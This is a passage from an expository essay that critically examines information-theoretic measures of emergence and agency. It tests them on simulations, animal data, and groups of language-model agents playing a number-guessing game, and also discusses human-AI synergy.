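Closure leaves a different choice open, because many groupings may be closed. For instance, we can group the five positions of a dial in 52 ways. If the dial never moves, all 52 groupings are closed, because it stays in whatever group it is in. If it moves on by one position every minute, and we use only the latest reading at each level, just two groupings are closed: the one that keeps all five positions separate and the one that puts them all together. If we use an unlimited record of past readings, all 52 are closed again. For example, a light that comes on only at position 3 will come on every five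 minutes, so knowing the dial's exact position doesn't improve a forecast based on the light's past.

On the whole, the tools support Dennett's position better than either of the other two. They need a frame, although Kagan and colleagues hope for tools that do not. But choosing a frame does not guarantee the result we want. A grouping that we would like to be closed may not be, and eight of the 15 groupings of the two-molecule gas are not. The tools support Dennett's position only on the existence of levels. They do not measure goals, so they cannot show which of several closed levels, if any, is an agent.

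### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, counts a system as an agent if its description from the intentional stance is short and efficient (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). By this standard, agents often contain other agents, as a firm contains departments and departments contain people. Game theory describes interactions between agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Kulveit thinks there is no equally good mathematics for interactions between a whole and its members.

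His example is a cult. Its members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, but they approve of what they are doing. If we write down what each member wants, it now agrees with what the cult wants, so the usual formulas show no conflict. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit sets three requirements for a better theory:

- The objects at every level are of the same type, so that a group of agents is again an agent and can belong to a larger one.
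- The theory can express real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense.
- The objects represent beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a firm's wish for more loyal staff.

Theories of voting fail the first requirement because the voters are agents but the result is only a decision or a contract. Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for separating an agent from its environment, fail the third because they represent actions but not goals. Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference, a neuroscience theory in which perception and action both reduce the gap between what a system predicts and what it senses. The theory treats nearly everything, at every level, as a kind of belief.

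Information decomposition meets the first requirement in a weak sense, because the parts and the whole are all variables, and a macro variable can be a part of something larger. ΦID also has terms for prediction in both directions between the parts and the whole. But it works poorly for the cult. If all the members behave alike, Ψ can fall below zero, as it does for ten coins in lockstep. The score would be lowest when the whole has taken over its members most completely, and it would be just as low for people who freely agreed with one another.

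Hierarchical emergence does better on the first requirement, since every level has an ε-machine and can be coarse-grained repeatedly. However, its hierarchy orders descriptions by how detailed they are, rather than placing members below groups. In the two-molecule gas, the position of molecule 1 and the number of molecules on the left are both closed levels, but neither is a coarse-graining of the other. A worker and a firm could be related in the same way, in which case the lattice of levels would not place the worker below the firm. The theory also cannot express that the firm wants its workers to change. Neither family represents goals, so both fail the third requirement.

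### Doubts about the project

One commenter on Kulveit's post argues against a fully general theory because, in physics, interactions at small and large scales can be completely different. This objection is stronger against using the same rules at every level than against using the same type of object, because two ε-machines are the same type of object even if their states and behavior differ.

Another commenter doubts that a single mathematical theory is the right aim, because economists and psychologists use mathematics for pieces of their subject and combine many tools to understand the whole. Kulveit replies that AI developers need to specify how a system's values may change, and that a mathematical specification would hold up better as systems become more capable. As an example, he compares training a model to minimise a formula for the difference between probability distributions with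 telling it in ordinary words to make what it reads less surprising. He expects heavy training on the verbal instruction to go wrong, because the model's own concept of surprise is probably unstable. His argument gives a reason to want a formal theory but no evidence that one exists.

The same commenter asks whether only the agent at the top matters for safety. Kulveit answers that "top" refers to composition, not power. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is above its members in his sense, but it is a weak agent.

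Kulveit and the commenter disagree most sharply about the mind. Kulveit expects the first artificial general intelligence to be a composite, much as a human mind is. He describes himself as having parts that want to reduce the risks from AI, drink good tea and spend time with his partner, and he compares a mind in which some desires suppress others to a dictatorship. The commenter responds that treating a single mind as several agents is a very poor model, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter says that anyone can describe a mind this way, but that the description is not very useful.

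This is the right objection by Dennett's standard, which Kulveit shares. If we infer a tea-loving part from someone's tea-drinking and use it only to predict more tea-drinking, the part explains nothing. We attributed beliefs to the lectern in the same way, by choosing ones that fit its staying put. To justify dividing the mind into agents, Kulveit would need to show that the division lets us predict something we couldn't predict from a list of the person's desires, such as how the person will behave when two of those desires conflict for the first time.

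## Do the measures tell agents from non-agents?

We can test the measures without settling every dispute about agency by using systems that most people would classify the same way, such as a monkey as an agent and a row of thermometers as a non-agent. A fair test needs both kinds of system, because a measure that identifies agents should separate them. When Rosas and colleagues introduced Ψ in 2020, they scored three systems they expected to be emergent but reported no score for a matched non-agent.

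### Gliders that collide and blocks that sit still

Their first system was the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Dennett used to illustrate real patterns. Some patterns, such as gliders and lightweight spaceships, travel across the grid. Rosas and colleagues placed two patterns facing each other on a 15 by 15 grid, choosing each at random from a glider, a spaceship or nothing, and varied their positions. They applied the game's rule 1,000 times, which was usually enough for the debris of a collision to settle.

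The parts were the 225 cells, and the macro variable V recorded which types of pattern were on the grid, regardless of position. Over 50,000 runs, the information V gave about its own future was 0.99, and Ψ was 0.58. Γ, the most information V gave about the future of any one cell, was only 0.009. Rosas and colleagues concluded that the patterns may be causally decoupled from the cells.

However, the experiment's design helps explain these numbers. V does not depend on position, and the patterns were placed at random, so a single cell was bound to reveal little about V.

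Still lifes, which are patterns that never change, can serve as a control. Suppose a grid whose edges wrap around contains either a block, which has four live cells, or a beehive, which has six. The two are equally likely, and the pattern's position is random. The type of pattern carries 1 bit about its own future. A given cell is alive in 4 of the block's 225 positions and 6 of the beehive's, so it provides 0.00066 bits about the type. Summed over all the cells, this comes to 0.15 bits, so Ψ is 0.85 bits and Γ is almost zero. An unchanging block therefore passes the same test as a colliding glider, for the same reason that two untouched coins do.

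### Flocks and fish

The second system was a flock of ten "boids", simulated birds that fly towards the centre of the flock, turn away from their nearest neighbour and align with others nearby. Rosas and colleagues varied the strength of avoidance and ran 25 simulations of 5,000 steps at each setting. The boids were the parts, and V was the flock's centre of mass.

The boids circled a slowly moving centre without avoidance and scattered when avoidance was strong. Ψ was positive only between these extremes, where flocks kept forming and breaking up. It was not positive for the scattered boids because the position of their centre barely predicted its later position. The circling boids had a predictable centre, but they moved so similarly that the information each boid gave about the centre's later position added up to more than the centre's own position gave.

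Sas and colleagues later repeated the simulation at three levels of avoidance, with 20 runs at each. They also scored recordings of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese sweetfish, swimming in a shallow tank.

| Group | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction for redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Boids circling rigidly | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids in a flexible flock | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids moving almost at random | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
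| Real fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The boids that move almost at random are the closest thing to a control, and their Ψ is clearly above zero. The flexible flock scores higher, by much more than the variation between runs. Ψ can therefore distinguish these two groups, but not with a threshold of zero.

The fish scores are harder to explain. Sas and colleagues expected the fish to resemble the flexible flock, but before correction the fish score lower than the boids that move almost at random. The first correction moves the fish to the top. The complete correction puts the rigid boids above the flexible flock, so the ranking depends on how much redundancy the correction adds back. Sas and colleagues say they would need to explore more settings and types of movement before drawing a firm conclusion.

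Both studies also processed the data in a way that weakens the result. To reduce the information the boids share, the researchers replaced each boid's position with its distance from a central point, then used only the change in that distance from one step to the next. But distances do not determine where the centre of mass is. If two boids are each 50 units from the central point, their centre of mass is at that point when they are on opposite sides of it and 50 units away when they are together. V therefore no longer supervenes on the recorded parts. The flock's centre is connected to the parts, unlike the Paris temperature that passes the test for three coins in London, but some of its score may come from the directions that the processing discarded.

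Boids could have a positive Ψ even if they ignored each other and formed no flock. Suppose that ten boids wander along a line independently, with positions that follow a bell curve, and that each boid's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its own position one step earlier. Their average position has the same correlation with its own past, so it provides 1.20 bits of information about the next average. Each boid's position provides 0.061 bits about the next average, for a total of 0.61. Ψ is the difference, 0.59 bits.

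### A monkey's wrist

For their third test, Rosas and colleagues used recordings from a macaque reaching with its right arm. The parts were 64 electrodes on the left side of its brain. The researchers used 60% of the recording to train a program to estimate the position of the monkey's wrist from the electrodes' current readings. V was this estimate. The wrist's actual position would not have qualified as V, probably because the electrodes miss some of the brain activity that moves the wrist.

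On the other 40% of the recording, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049 for predicting the program's estimate from its own value 8 milliseconds earlier. Ψ remained positive for predictions up to about 0.2 seconds ahead. Rosas and colleagues describe the analysis as a proof of concept and conclude that information about movement emerges from cortical activity.

The monkey is an agent, but its agency may not have produced the score. A wrist hardly moves in 8 milliseconds, so any good estimate of its position will predict its own next value well. This effect can be large. If we record the same movements of the wandering boids ten times as often, Ψ rises from 0.59 to 2.05 bits, although the boids still ignore each other.

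### Networks that learn

Researchers can also score the same system before and after training. In a gene regulatory network, genes switch each other on and off through the molecules they produce. Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021), in *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, looked for lasting changes in the behaviour of simulated networks after a brief event. Their models predict that networks from a wide range of organisms have several kinds of memory, including the kind Pavlov found in dogs. A network that receives a neutral stimulus together with one that triggers a response can later respond to the neutral stimulus alone. The researchers suggest that doctors might use such learning to get the benefits of powerful drugs with fewer side effects.

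Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, found that this conditioning raises a measure of emergence from the ΦID family. The parts are the components of the simulated network, and the measure does not require a chosen macro variable. We would expect this result if emergence increased as a network became more like an agent.

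But a related study, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, reports that the gain in score remains after researchers erase the response a network learned. The score may therefore reflect a lasting change in the network's activity, whether or not that activity is still useful. Two controls would help to distinguish these cases. One is a network that receives the same stimuli at unrelated times, so that it has nothing to associate. The other is a randomly wired network, which Biswas and colleagues included in their earlier work on memory.

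Reservoir computers can forecast well without being agents. They feed a signal into a network with fixed connections and train only the final step, which turns the network's activity into a forecast. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* reports a two-way link between how well such networks predict and how emergent their activity is. It also reports that networks wired like the human brain predicted no better than randomly wired ones. These networks do not act on the signal they forecast and have nothing at stake in being right. If their emergence rises with their accuracy, the measure is tracking something that agents and non-agents have in common.

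### Birds that predict their neighbours

*What the flock knows that the birds do not* (Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a simulated flock can be a joint agent. In the simulation, 100 birds on a 10-by-10 grid each head in one of four directions. The birds use active inference, so each predicts its neighbours' headings and chooses its own heading to keep its predictions accurate. Over time, large groups come to face the same way.

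A predator appears briefly in a random square at step 5, before a large flock has formed, and in another at step 35, after one has formed. Nearby birds turn at random, and the alarm spreads to their neighbours. The researchers treated the headings of two birds as sources and the quarter of the grid where the predator appeared as the target. They used PID to divide the information that the sources gave about the target, for all 4,950 pairs of birds across 1,000 runs.

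For the second predator, the headings of two birds showed synergy but no significant redundant or unique information. For the first predator, the average synergy was no higher than chance. Birds in adjacent squares showed synergy for both predators, birds three or five squares apart showed it only for the second, and birds seven squares apart showed it for neither.

The unformed flock contains the same birds following the same rules, so it is a valid control for flocking. It doesn't control for agency, because the birds are agents by design in both conditions. The synergy also has a simpler explanation than collective knowledge.

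Suppose a flock's heading varies at random from run to run, and a predator is equally likely to be in any quarter of the grid. If the predator is in the same quarter as two particular birds, each bird independently picks one of the four directions at random. Otherwise, both keep the flock's heading. One bird's heading alone gives no information about the predator's location, because all four directions are equally likely wherever the predator is. But if the two headings differ, the predator must be in the birds' quarter. Together, the headings provide 0.49 bits of information about the predator's location, all of it synergy.

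This would explain why the first predator produced synergy only between adjacent birds, which are likely to align before a large flock forms. It also suggests that an observer who compares two birds can find the synergy whether or not the flock uses it. Maisto and colleagues built their grid on the Potts model, which physicists use to study spins, the tiny magnets inside a material. A sheet of aligned spins disturbed in one corner could show the same synergy and would make a good non-agent control.

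Maisto and colleagues also report that the flock lost its alignment faster after the second predator than after the first, although the alarm spread at the same rate both times. They suggest that information travels more efficiently through a flock that has already formed. But a well-aligned flock has more alignment to lose, so a faster loss does not by itself show that the flock senses the predator as a unit.

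They base the flock's boundary on a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. To find one, they count how often each pair of birds faces the same way, then place the birds along a line so that those that often match are close together. The two ends of the line represent the inside and outside of the flock. The birds nearest the middle, typically 10% to 20% of them, form the blanket.

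This method will always find a blanket, even among birds with random headings, because some birds are always nearest the middle. It also doesn't check whether the inside and outside are independent given the blanket, so it provides little evidence that the boundary it draws is real.

### Units that begin to respond together

Tissot, Levin and colleagues, in *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, focus more on what a group can do than on how much information it carries. Each unit in their model is an agent only in the minimal sense that it can take one of two actions to reduce its stress. They then add positive feedback on the timing of the units' responses, so the units tend to synchronize like weakly connected pendulums. Groups of units quite suddenly begin to respond to outside stress as single units did before, and the system gets better at solving problems.

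This is closer to a test of agency than a positive Ψ is, because it depends on whether the group achieves something. But it compares units before and after they synchronise, and they count as agents in both cases. A suitable non-agent control would be a set of pendulums that synchronise just as well but have no stress to reduce.

If synchronised units come to carry the same information, Ψ could drop just when the group begins to act as one. The same could happen with Kulveit's cult.

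### Finding the right baseline

Since independent parts can score well above zero, we need to know what score to expect without interaction. Surrogate data can provide this baseline. For one long recording, a common method is to shift the parts in time:

1. Choose a different delay for each part, long enough that its earlier and later readings are nearly unrelated.
2. Move each part's series by its delay, and wrap the end around to the beginning.
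3. Recalculate the macro variable from the shifted parts, then recalculate the score.
4. Repeat with many sets of delays, and see how often the surrogates score as high as the original.

Shifting a series in time keeps its own pattern but removes its relationship to the others. For the ten boids that wander independently, the original and the shifted surrogates both score about 0.59 bits, so the score gives no evidence of interaction. For a real flock, a clear difference between the original and the surrogates would show that the boids' movements are related.

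Preserving the rhythm matters because successive readings often repeat much of the same information. If two series each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous values, 10,000 readings of each provide only as much evidence about whether the two are related as about 1,050 independent readings would. Shuffling the readings would destroy the rhythm and make chance relationships look rarer than they are.

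Slow drift is harder to handle. If the animals in a colony slow down as the room cools over an afternoon, their records will look related even if they ignore each other. Shifted records will look related too, because they still slow down for most of their length, which is a sign of the problem. But wrapping joins the cold end of the afternoon to its warm beginning and creates a jump that was not in the data. Removing the trend first or comparing several afternoons is usually better.

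### Samples, bins and convenient variables

A small sample makes unrelated variables look informative, because chance patterns in the data resemble real ones. If one variable has *a* possible values, another has *b*, and we have N independent observations, then the estimated mutual information between unrelated variables is on average about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

as long as N is large compared with the number of combinations. In the study by Maisto and colleagues, two birds have 16 combinations of headings, and there are 1,000 runs. With four quarters of the grid as the target, the formula gives about 0.03 bits. With all 100 squares as the target, chance alone would produce more than 1 bit. Maisto and colleagues merged the squares into quarters partly to avoid this bias.

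They also shuffled the predator's locations 500 times and recalculated the information. The shuffled data have the same sampling bias as the original, so they show how much information appears by chance. They treated values above the 95th percentile as significant. About three of the 60 time steps in each curve would pass that threshold by chance, but a peak just after the predator's arrival is more convincing than three scattered steps. The shuffling tests whether the birds' headings are related to the predator's location, but not whether the birds interact. Testing for interaction would require breaking the link between one bird and another.

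Bins can also create false alarms if they are coarser for the parts than for the whole. Suppose two dials always show the same number from 0 to 7 and never move during a run. Let V be the number on the first dial, which carries 3 bits about its own future. Each dial carries the same 3 bits, so Ψ = 3 − 6 = −3. If we keep the exact number for V but record only whether each dial's number is odd or even, each dial provides 1 bit, and Ψ becomes 3 − 2 = 1.

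We can detect this mistake by binning surrogate data in the same way. If we pair the first dial from one run with the second dial from another, we break the link between them, but Ψ rises to 2, so the link cannot explain the positive score. We can correct the mistake by binning the parts first and calculating V from the binned values. V then carries 1 bit, and Ψ is −1.

Finally, researchers may choose a macro variable because it scores well. If they try 20 unrelated candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The surrogate test must therefore repeat the whole search, not just the final calculation. For the monkey, this would mean shifting the wrist recording in time, training a new program to estimate the shifted movements, and scoring its output. Rosas and colleagues calculated Ψ on data that the program had not seen in training, which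 keeps memorised accidents from raising the score. But a program trained to follow a slow-moving wrist may still pick out slow brain signals, whose past predicts their future well whatever they represent.

### Interaction or a common cause

Suppose ten thermometers hang in one room. Each shows the room's temperature plus its own random error, which is new at every reading. The temperature is constant within a day but varies between days, with a tenth of the variance of the errors. If the temperature and the errors follow bell curves and V is the average reading, V carries 0.21 bits about its own future. Each thermometer carries 0.034 bits about V's future, so Ψ is −0.13.

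The first correction for redundancy, using Barrett's rule, raises the score to 0.17. The average is more informative than any one thermometer, but the thermometers do not affect each other. The fish score also becomes positive only after correction, so it should be interpreted with caution. The fish respond to each other, but they also share a tank and any disturbance to its water.

Shifting the parts in time does not solve this problem. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of Team Dynamics in Football Matches*, for example, applies the emergence criterion of Rosas and colleagues to football teams, whose players react to one another but also all follow the ball. Shifting one player's record by ten minutes breaks his link to both his teammates and the ball, so a drop in the emergence score could come from losing either link.

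Researchers can rule out an outside signal as the reason the parts move together if they can repeat that signal, as Gal and Kronauer did by heating their ants to the same temperature 24 times. This isn't possible in a football match, because nobody can make the ball follow the same path each time. Even in the laboratory, an unrecorded vibration that differed between trials could make the ants move together.

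No analysis of the recordings alone can rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose one ant moves or stays still at random each minute, and a second ant copies her a minute later. Now suppose the ants ignore each other, but a hidden vibration that is just as random controls the first ant's movements and, a minute later, the second's. The two cases produce exactly the same records. In both, the first ant's behaviour provides 1 bit about what the second will do next, and every surrogate test gives the same result.

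Mediano and colleagues attribute the gap between prediction and causation to hidden variables of this kind, and say that the two kinds of analysis agree once researchers have measured everything relevant. But the records of the two ants contain no sign that anything is missing. To find out whether the second ant was copying the first or responding to a hidden vibration, someone has to hold the first ant still. If the second ant was copying, it will stop moving too, but a vibration would still make it move.

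In a simulation, researchers can easily run this experiment by switching off the rules that connect the boids, starting them from the same positions, and scoring the result. That would give a control in which the parts certainly do not interact, without surrogate data.

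## What do the tests show about groups of AI agents?

Researchers now often have several language models (programs trained to predict text) work on one task. Such a group is easier to test for emergence than a school of fish or a football team, because researchers can record everything each member receives and produces, and can rerun the same group with one thing changed. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied emergence by decomposition to 600 such groups. He calls the members agents, as AI researchers usually do, whether or not they would meet the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues.

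### The number-guessing game

Each of ten agents guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 55. If everyone guesses 5 and then everyone guesses 6, the total goes from 50 to 60. Agents that all reason alike will swing between these two totals. To reach 55, some have to guess higher than others. Goldstone and colleagues, who invented the game, found that groups of people reliably solve it by taking on complementary roles.

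A single player who guessed the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine attempts. The game therefore can't show that groups do better than individuals, and Riedl doesn't claim it does.

He first ran 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, to see what makes the game hard. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. For the main experiment he used groups of ten at a temperature of 1 and played 200 games in each of three conditions:

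- In the plain condition, the prompt explains the game and tells each agent to guess the midpoint of the range that remains.
- In the persona condition, the prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who lives in Berlin and likes classical music.
- In the theory-of-mind condition, named after the ability to reason about what others think, each agent has a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adapt its own guess "to complement the group".

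The last prompt directly asks for complementary behaviour, so agents that show it under that prompt are following instructions. This is still hard for agents that can't see each other.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Any differences in how the groups coordinated therefore did not clearly help them win.

### What Riedl measured

Riedl described each agent's state by how far its guess was from an equal share of the target. The macro variable V was the group's error, meaning the total of the guesses minus the target. Because the games were short, he sorted the values of each variable into just two bins, high and low. He then calculated four quantities:

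- Ψ, for the group's error.
- The synergy that two agents' guesses carry about their own next guesses, which is emergence capacity for a pair. He took the median over all 45 pairs.
- I₃, the information that three agents' guesses carry about the group's next error.
- G₃, the amount by which I₃ exceeds the information from the best pair among the three.

He compared each score with scores from shuffled versions of the same game. The table shows some of the results. Its p-values test whether scores were typically higher than in the shuffled games. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

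| Condition | Ψ | Groups that pass the test for pair synergy | I₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 37% | p = 0.974 |
| Persona | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 44% | p = 0.846 |
| Theory of mind | p = 0.02 | 18% | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

### Single games and pooled results

Only 21 of the 600 games (about 3.5%) had a Ψ significantly higher than in their own shuffled versions at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 30. Yet when Riedl used Fisher's method to combine the p-values from the separate tests, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

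Both results can be right, because Fisher's method uses every p-value, not just those below 0.05. If the real games were no different from the shuffled ones, about half would score above the median of their shuffled versions, but at least three quarters did. Similarly, three heads in four coin tosses wouldn't suggest a biased coin, but 450 heads in 600 tosses would.

The pooled result therefore supports a claim about the games as a set, but it does not show that any particular group was emergent. Determining whether a particular team of AI agents has become a collective requires evidence about that team specifically.

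The theory-of-mind condition has the weakest evidence for a raised Ψ and the fewest groups that pass the test for pair synergy. In a web summary of the paper, Riedl nevertheless describes both measures as significantly elevated in that condition and takes this as a sign of deeper integration.

A stricter analysis favours Riedl's view. He sorted the guesses into three bins and subtracted what a simple program would have guessed if it only followed the feedback. Pair synergy then remained in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.025) but not in the other two. When he kept the three bins but removed only a steady trend, the result reversed, and synergy appeared in the other two conditions but not in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.991). Riedl trusts the stricter baseline and attributes the second result to sparse data. He may be right, but the choice of baseline determines which prompt seems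 to produce more synergy.

### What the shuffled games leave in place

Riedl shuffled the games in two ways. One swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the total but destroys the record of who guessed what. If the score drops, it depends on which agent makes which guess. This could happen because the agents have different habits, even if they never respond to each other.

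The other way of shuffling, as the paper's appendix describes it, cuts a game into blocks of two rounds and puts the blocks in the same random order for all ten agents. This destroys most of the order of the rounds but preserves which guesses the agents made at the same time. If a real game scores higher than its shuffled versions, earlier rounds help to predict later ones, but this doesn't show that the agents depend on each other.

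The two coins that separate machines turn over would pass this test, although they never interact. Shuffling their record in two-minute blocks, with both coins moved together, reduces the Ψ for whether they match from 0.320 bits to about 0.075. In the main text, Riedl describes this surrogate as keeping each agent's own pattern while disrupting the alignment between agents. A shuffle that did this would be a better test of interaction.

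Ψ can also be higher than in shuffled data without being positive. Since V has only two bins, Ψ can't be higher than 1 bit. But Riedl's corrected scores, which subtract the median of the shuffled games, go up to 4.88. That is possible only if the median for the shuffled versions of that game was about −3.9 or less. The subtraction makes sense because short games inflate each of the ten amounts that Ψ subtracts. However, the proof that a positive value is sufficient for emergence applies to Ψ, not to the corrected score.

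The agents in this game clearly interact, because each guess affects the total and every agent hears the result. It is harder to tell whether they do anything more than follow the feedback. Suppose nine players can guess only "high" or "low", and the majority determines the feedback. After "too low", each player guesses high with a probability of 0.6, and after "too high", each guesses low with the same probability. No player considers the others. The feedback in one round carries 0.163 bits about the feedback in the next, and the nine guesses taken separately carry a total of 0.142 bits, so Ψ is small but positive, at about 0.02 bits.

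Because the players are programs, researchers could run a direct control by showing all ten agents the feedback from another group's game. The agents would still share a signal, but their guesses would no longer affect it. If the synergy remained, it would have to come from the shared signal and not from the agents' effects on each other.

### Stability and roles

The clearest effect of the theory-of-mind prompt is on I₃. Three agents' guesses help to predict the group's next error in that condition but not in the other two. Riedl compares this to a system leaving a chaotic state and settling into a stable one.

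But in the same condition G₃ is about zero, so the third agent adds almost nothing to what the best pair provides. Riedl suggests that because the agents can't see each other, they align with the feedback they all receive, which makes the group stable but redundant. In this respect the most stable groups are more like the ten coins in lockstep than the three coins whose parity never changes. A G₃ near zero doesn't rule out synergy that appears only among four or more agents.

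To look for roles, Riedl fitted three statistical models to each game. The first assumes that all the agents guess alike apart from noise. The second lets each agent guess persistently higher or lower than the others, and the third also lets each agent's guesses change at their own rate. The models with individual differences fit better than the first most often in the theory-of-mind groups, less often in the persona groups, and least often in the plain groups.

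Neither the particular personas in a group nor the group's diversity had a significant effect on success. Riedl suggests that a persona works as a marker around which an agent can build its differences from the others.

Groups whose agents take on different roles can still fail to solve the game, though. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 86% of the plain groups had significant differences between agents, but only 11% solved the game.

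### Synergy, redundancy and success

Relating synergy to success is difficult because a game ends when the group wins. Unsuccessful groups play longer and have more time to develop patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds. About 23% of the games had already ended by then, so he gave more weight to the remaining games that resembled them in difficulty.

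Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). The odds ratio of success for one unit of synergy was about 27% higher with each extra unit of redundancy. Riedl concludes that a group does best when its members share an aim and make different contributions towards it.

This account of teamwork is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Ten rounds give only nine steps from one round to the next, and the calculation for a pair of agents divides these among 16 combinations of present and future guesses. Groups with a lot of both synergy and redundancy also have more predictive information overall, so orderly games may simply go better. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting the total information alongside summary scores such as Ψ, and doing so would help here.

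Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy. The result fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.053).

### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, playing 100 games in each condition.

| Model | Success: plain / persona / theory of mind | Pooled p-value for Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | 1.000 |
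| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 | 51% / 71% / 58% | 0.00024 |

Riedl describes emergent synergy as robust across the more capable models. The pooled test for Ψ supports this for Llama 70B and Qwen3 but not for Gemini, which had the highest success rates. In the two conditions with personas, Gemini did pass a second test, which checks whether the typical corrected score is above zero. All four models passed the pooled test for pair synergy, including Llama 8B, whose groups usually failed at the task, so pair synergy doesn't show that a group performs well. For Ψ, the number of games that pass individually is a poor guide to the pooled result. About 3.3% of Llama 8B's games passed, nearly the same as for GPT-4.1, but Llama 8B's pooled p-value was 1.

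The Qwen3 agents often got stuck. An agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, notice that there is no whole number in between, and keep rereading the instructions because it had not considered that the other agents' guesses could change. Other Qwen3 agents did consider this but could not decide what to assume about the others. Riedl fixed the problem by adding an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering more than once. This instruction probably makes an agent's next guess easier to predict from its present one, so the Qwen3 scores are not directly comparable with the rest.

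Riedl warns against taking synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition or consciousness. He treats it as a structural relationship between parts and wholes, which also arises in very simple systems, including models of contagion. But he makes stronger claims elsewhere. The paper describes the theory-of-mind groups as goal-directed units, and Riedl writes in the web summary that such a group "behaves like a coherent unit, not a committee".

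The experiment can't show that the group itself has a goal. Each agent had instructions to help reach the target, and the rules never changed, so the results would look the same whether the group was pursuing the target or each of the ten agents was.

### A person and an AI

The same question applies to a smaller group, a person working with an AI system. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed the results of 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI model. They report that working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23.

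These are gains over people working alone. In much of the research on human-AI teams, synergy means that the pair also does better than the AI alone, which is harder to achieve. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining their answers uses only their overall accuracy. For example, if the person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who knows only these two figures can do no better than always follow the AI. To beat 90%, the pair needs a way to tell when the person is more likely than the AI to be right.

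Riedl and Rosas argue that the data also show synergy in the sense used in information decomposition. They divide the information that the person (H) and the AI (A) carry about the pair's result (Y) into the usual four amounts, then try to rule out everything except synergy as an explanation for the improvement:

1. The improvement is not unique to the person, because skill at solving problems alone and skill at solving them with an AI are statistically distinct. People also improve on problems that neither they nor the AI could solve alone.
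2. It is not unique to the AI, because people improve even on problems that the AI fails by itself. On those problems, the AI's own result carries almost no information about Y, and its unique information can't be larger than that.
3. It is not redundant, because on problems that are too hard for the person as well, the person's information also falls towards zero. Redundancy can't exceed the smaller of the two sources' information.

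Riedl and Rosas conclude that whatever remains is a lower bound on synergy.

However, choosing the problems in this way also removes the synergy, because a source carries information only if it varies. If the AI fails every problem in the chosen set, its failures provide no information about the pair's result, whether or not we also know how the person did. If the person also fails them all, the two sources together carry zero bits, so there is no information to decompose. Suppose neither can solve any of 100 problems alone, but the pair solves 35. The entropy of the pair's result is 0.934 bits, but H and A provide none of it, so the decomposition does not describe the pair's improvement.

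Letting A stand for what the AI writes during the conversation, which does vary, does not repair the argument. The second step then fails, because the AI's failure on its own no longer shows that A is uninformative. An AI that gives the wrong final answer may still supply the right formula, and someone who read its messages could predict which problems the pair would solve. That information could be unique to the AI.

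The underlying mistake is treating better performance as information. If the pair solved all 100 problems, their teamwork would be as good as possible, but the result would never vary, so both its entropy and the synergy would be zero.

Riedl and Rosas anticipate a different objection, that the AI may only prompt people to use knowledge they already have. They reply that this counts as synergy by definition, because the knowledge shows up only when the person and the AI work together. That is true if H stands for the answers people give alone, but if it stands for what they know, the information is unique to the person.

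Researchers have also found that people who are better at reasoning about other minds do better when working with an AI, but not when working alone. The estimated benefit of the AI for someone with no such ability is close to zero, but this estimate is very uncertain (the interval is −0.84 to 0.70), so the benefit could be large. The researchers only measured this ability and did not manipulate it, so something related to it could explain the better results.

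Human-AI pairs may still have synergy. Riedl and Rosas mention that the same study also estimated a decomposition directly and found credible evidence of some synergy. That estimate doesn't depend on the argument by elimination. Still, they infer from the pattern of results that only the person was adapting to the partner. This looks more like someone learning to use a tool than two parts forming a joint agent.

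### Larger groups that communicate

The agents in the guessing game never exchange messages, but *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* examines teams of AI agents and simulated human collaborators that share a workspace and have to coordinate before they submit an answer. In 1,482 sessions, adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating their contributions.

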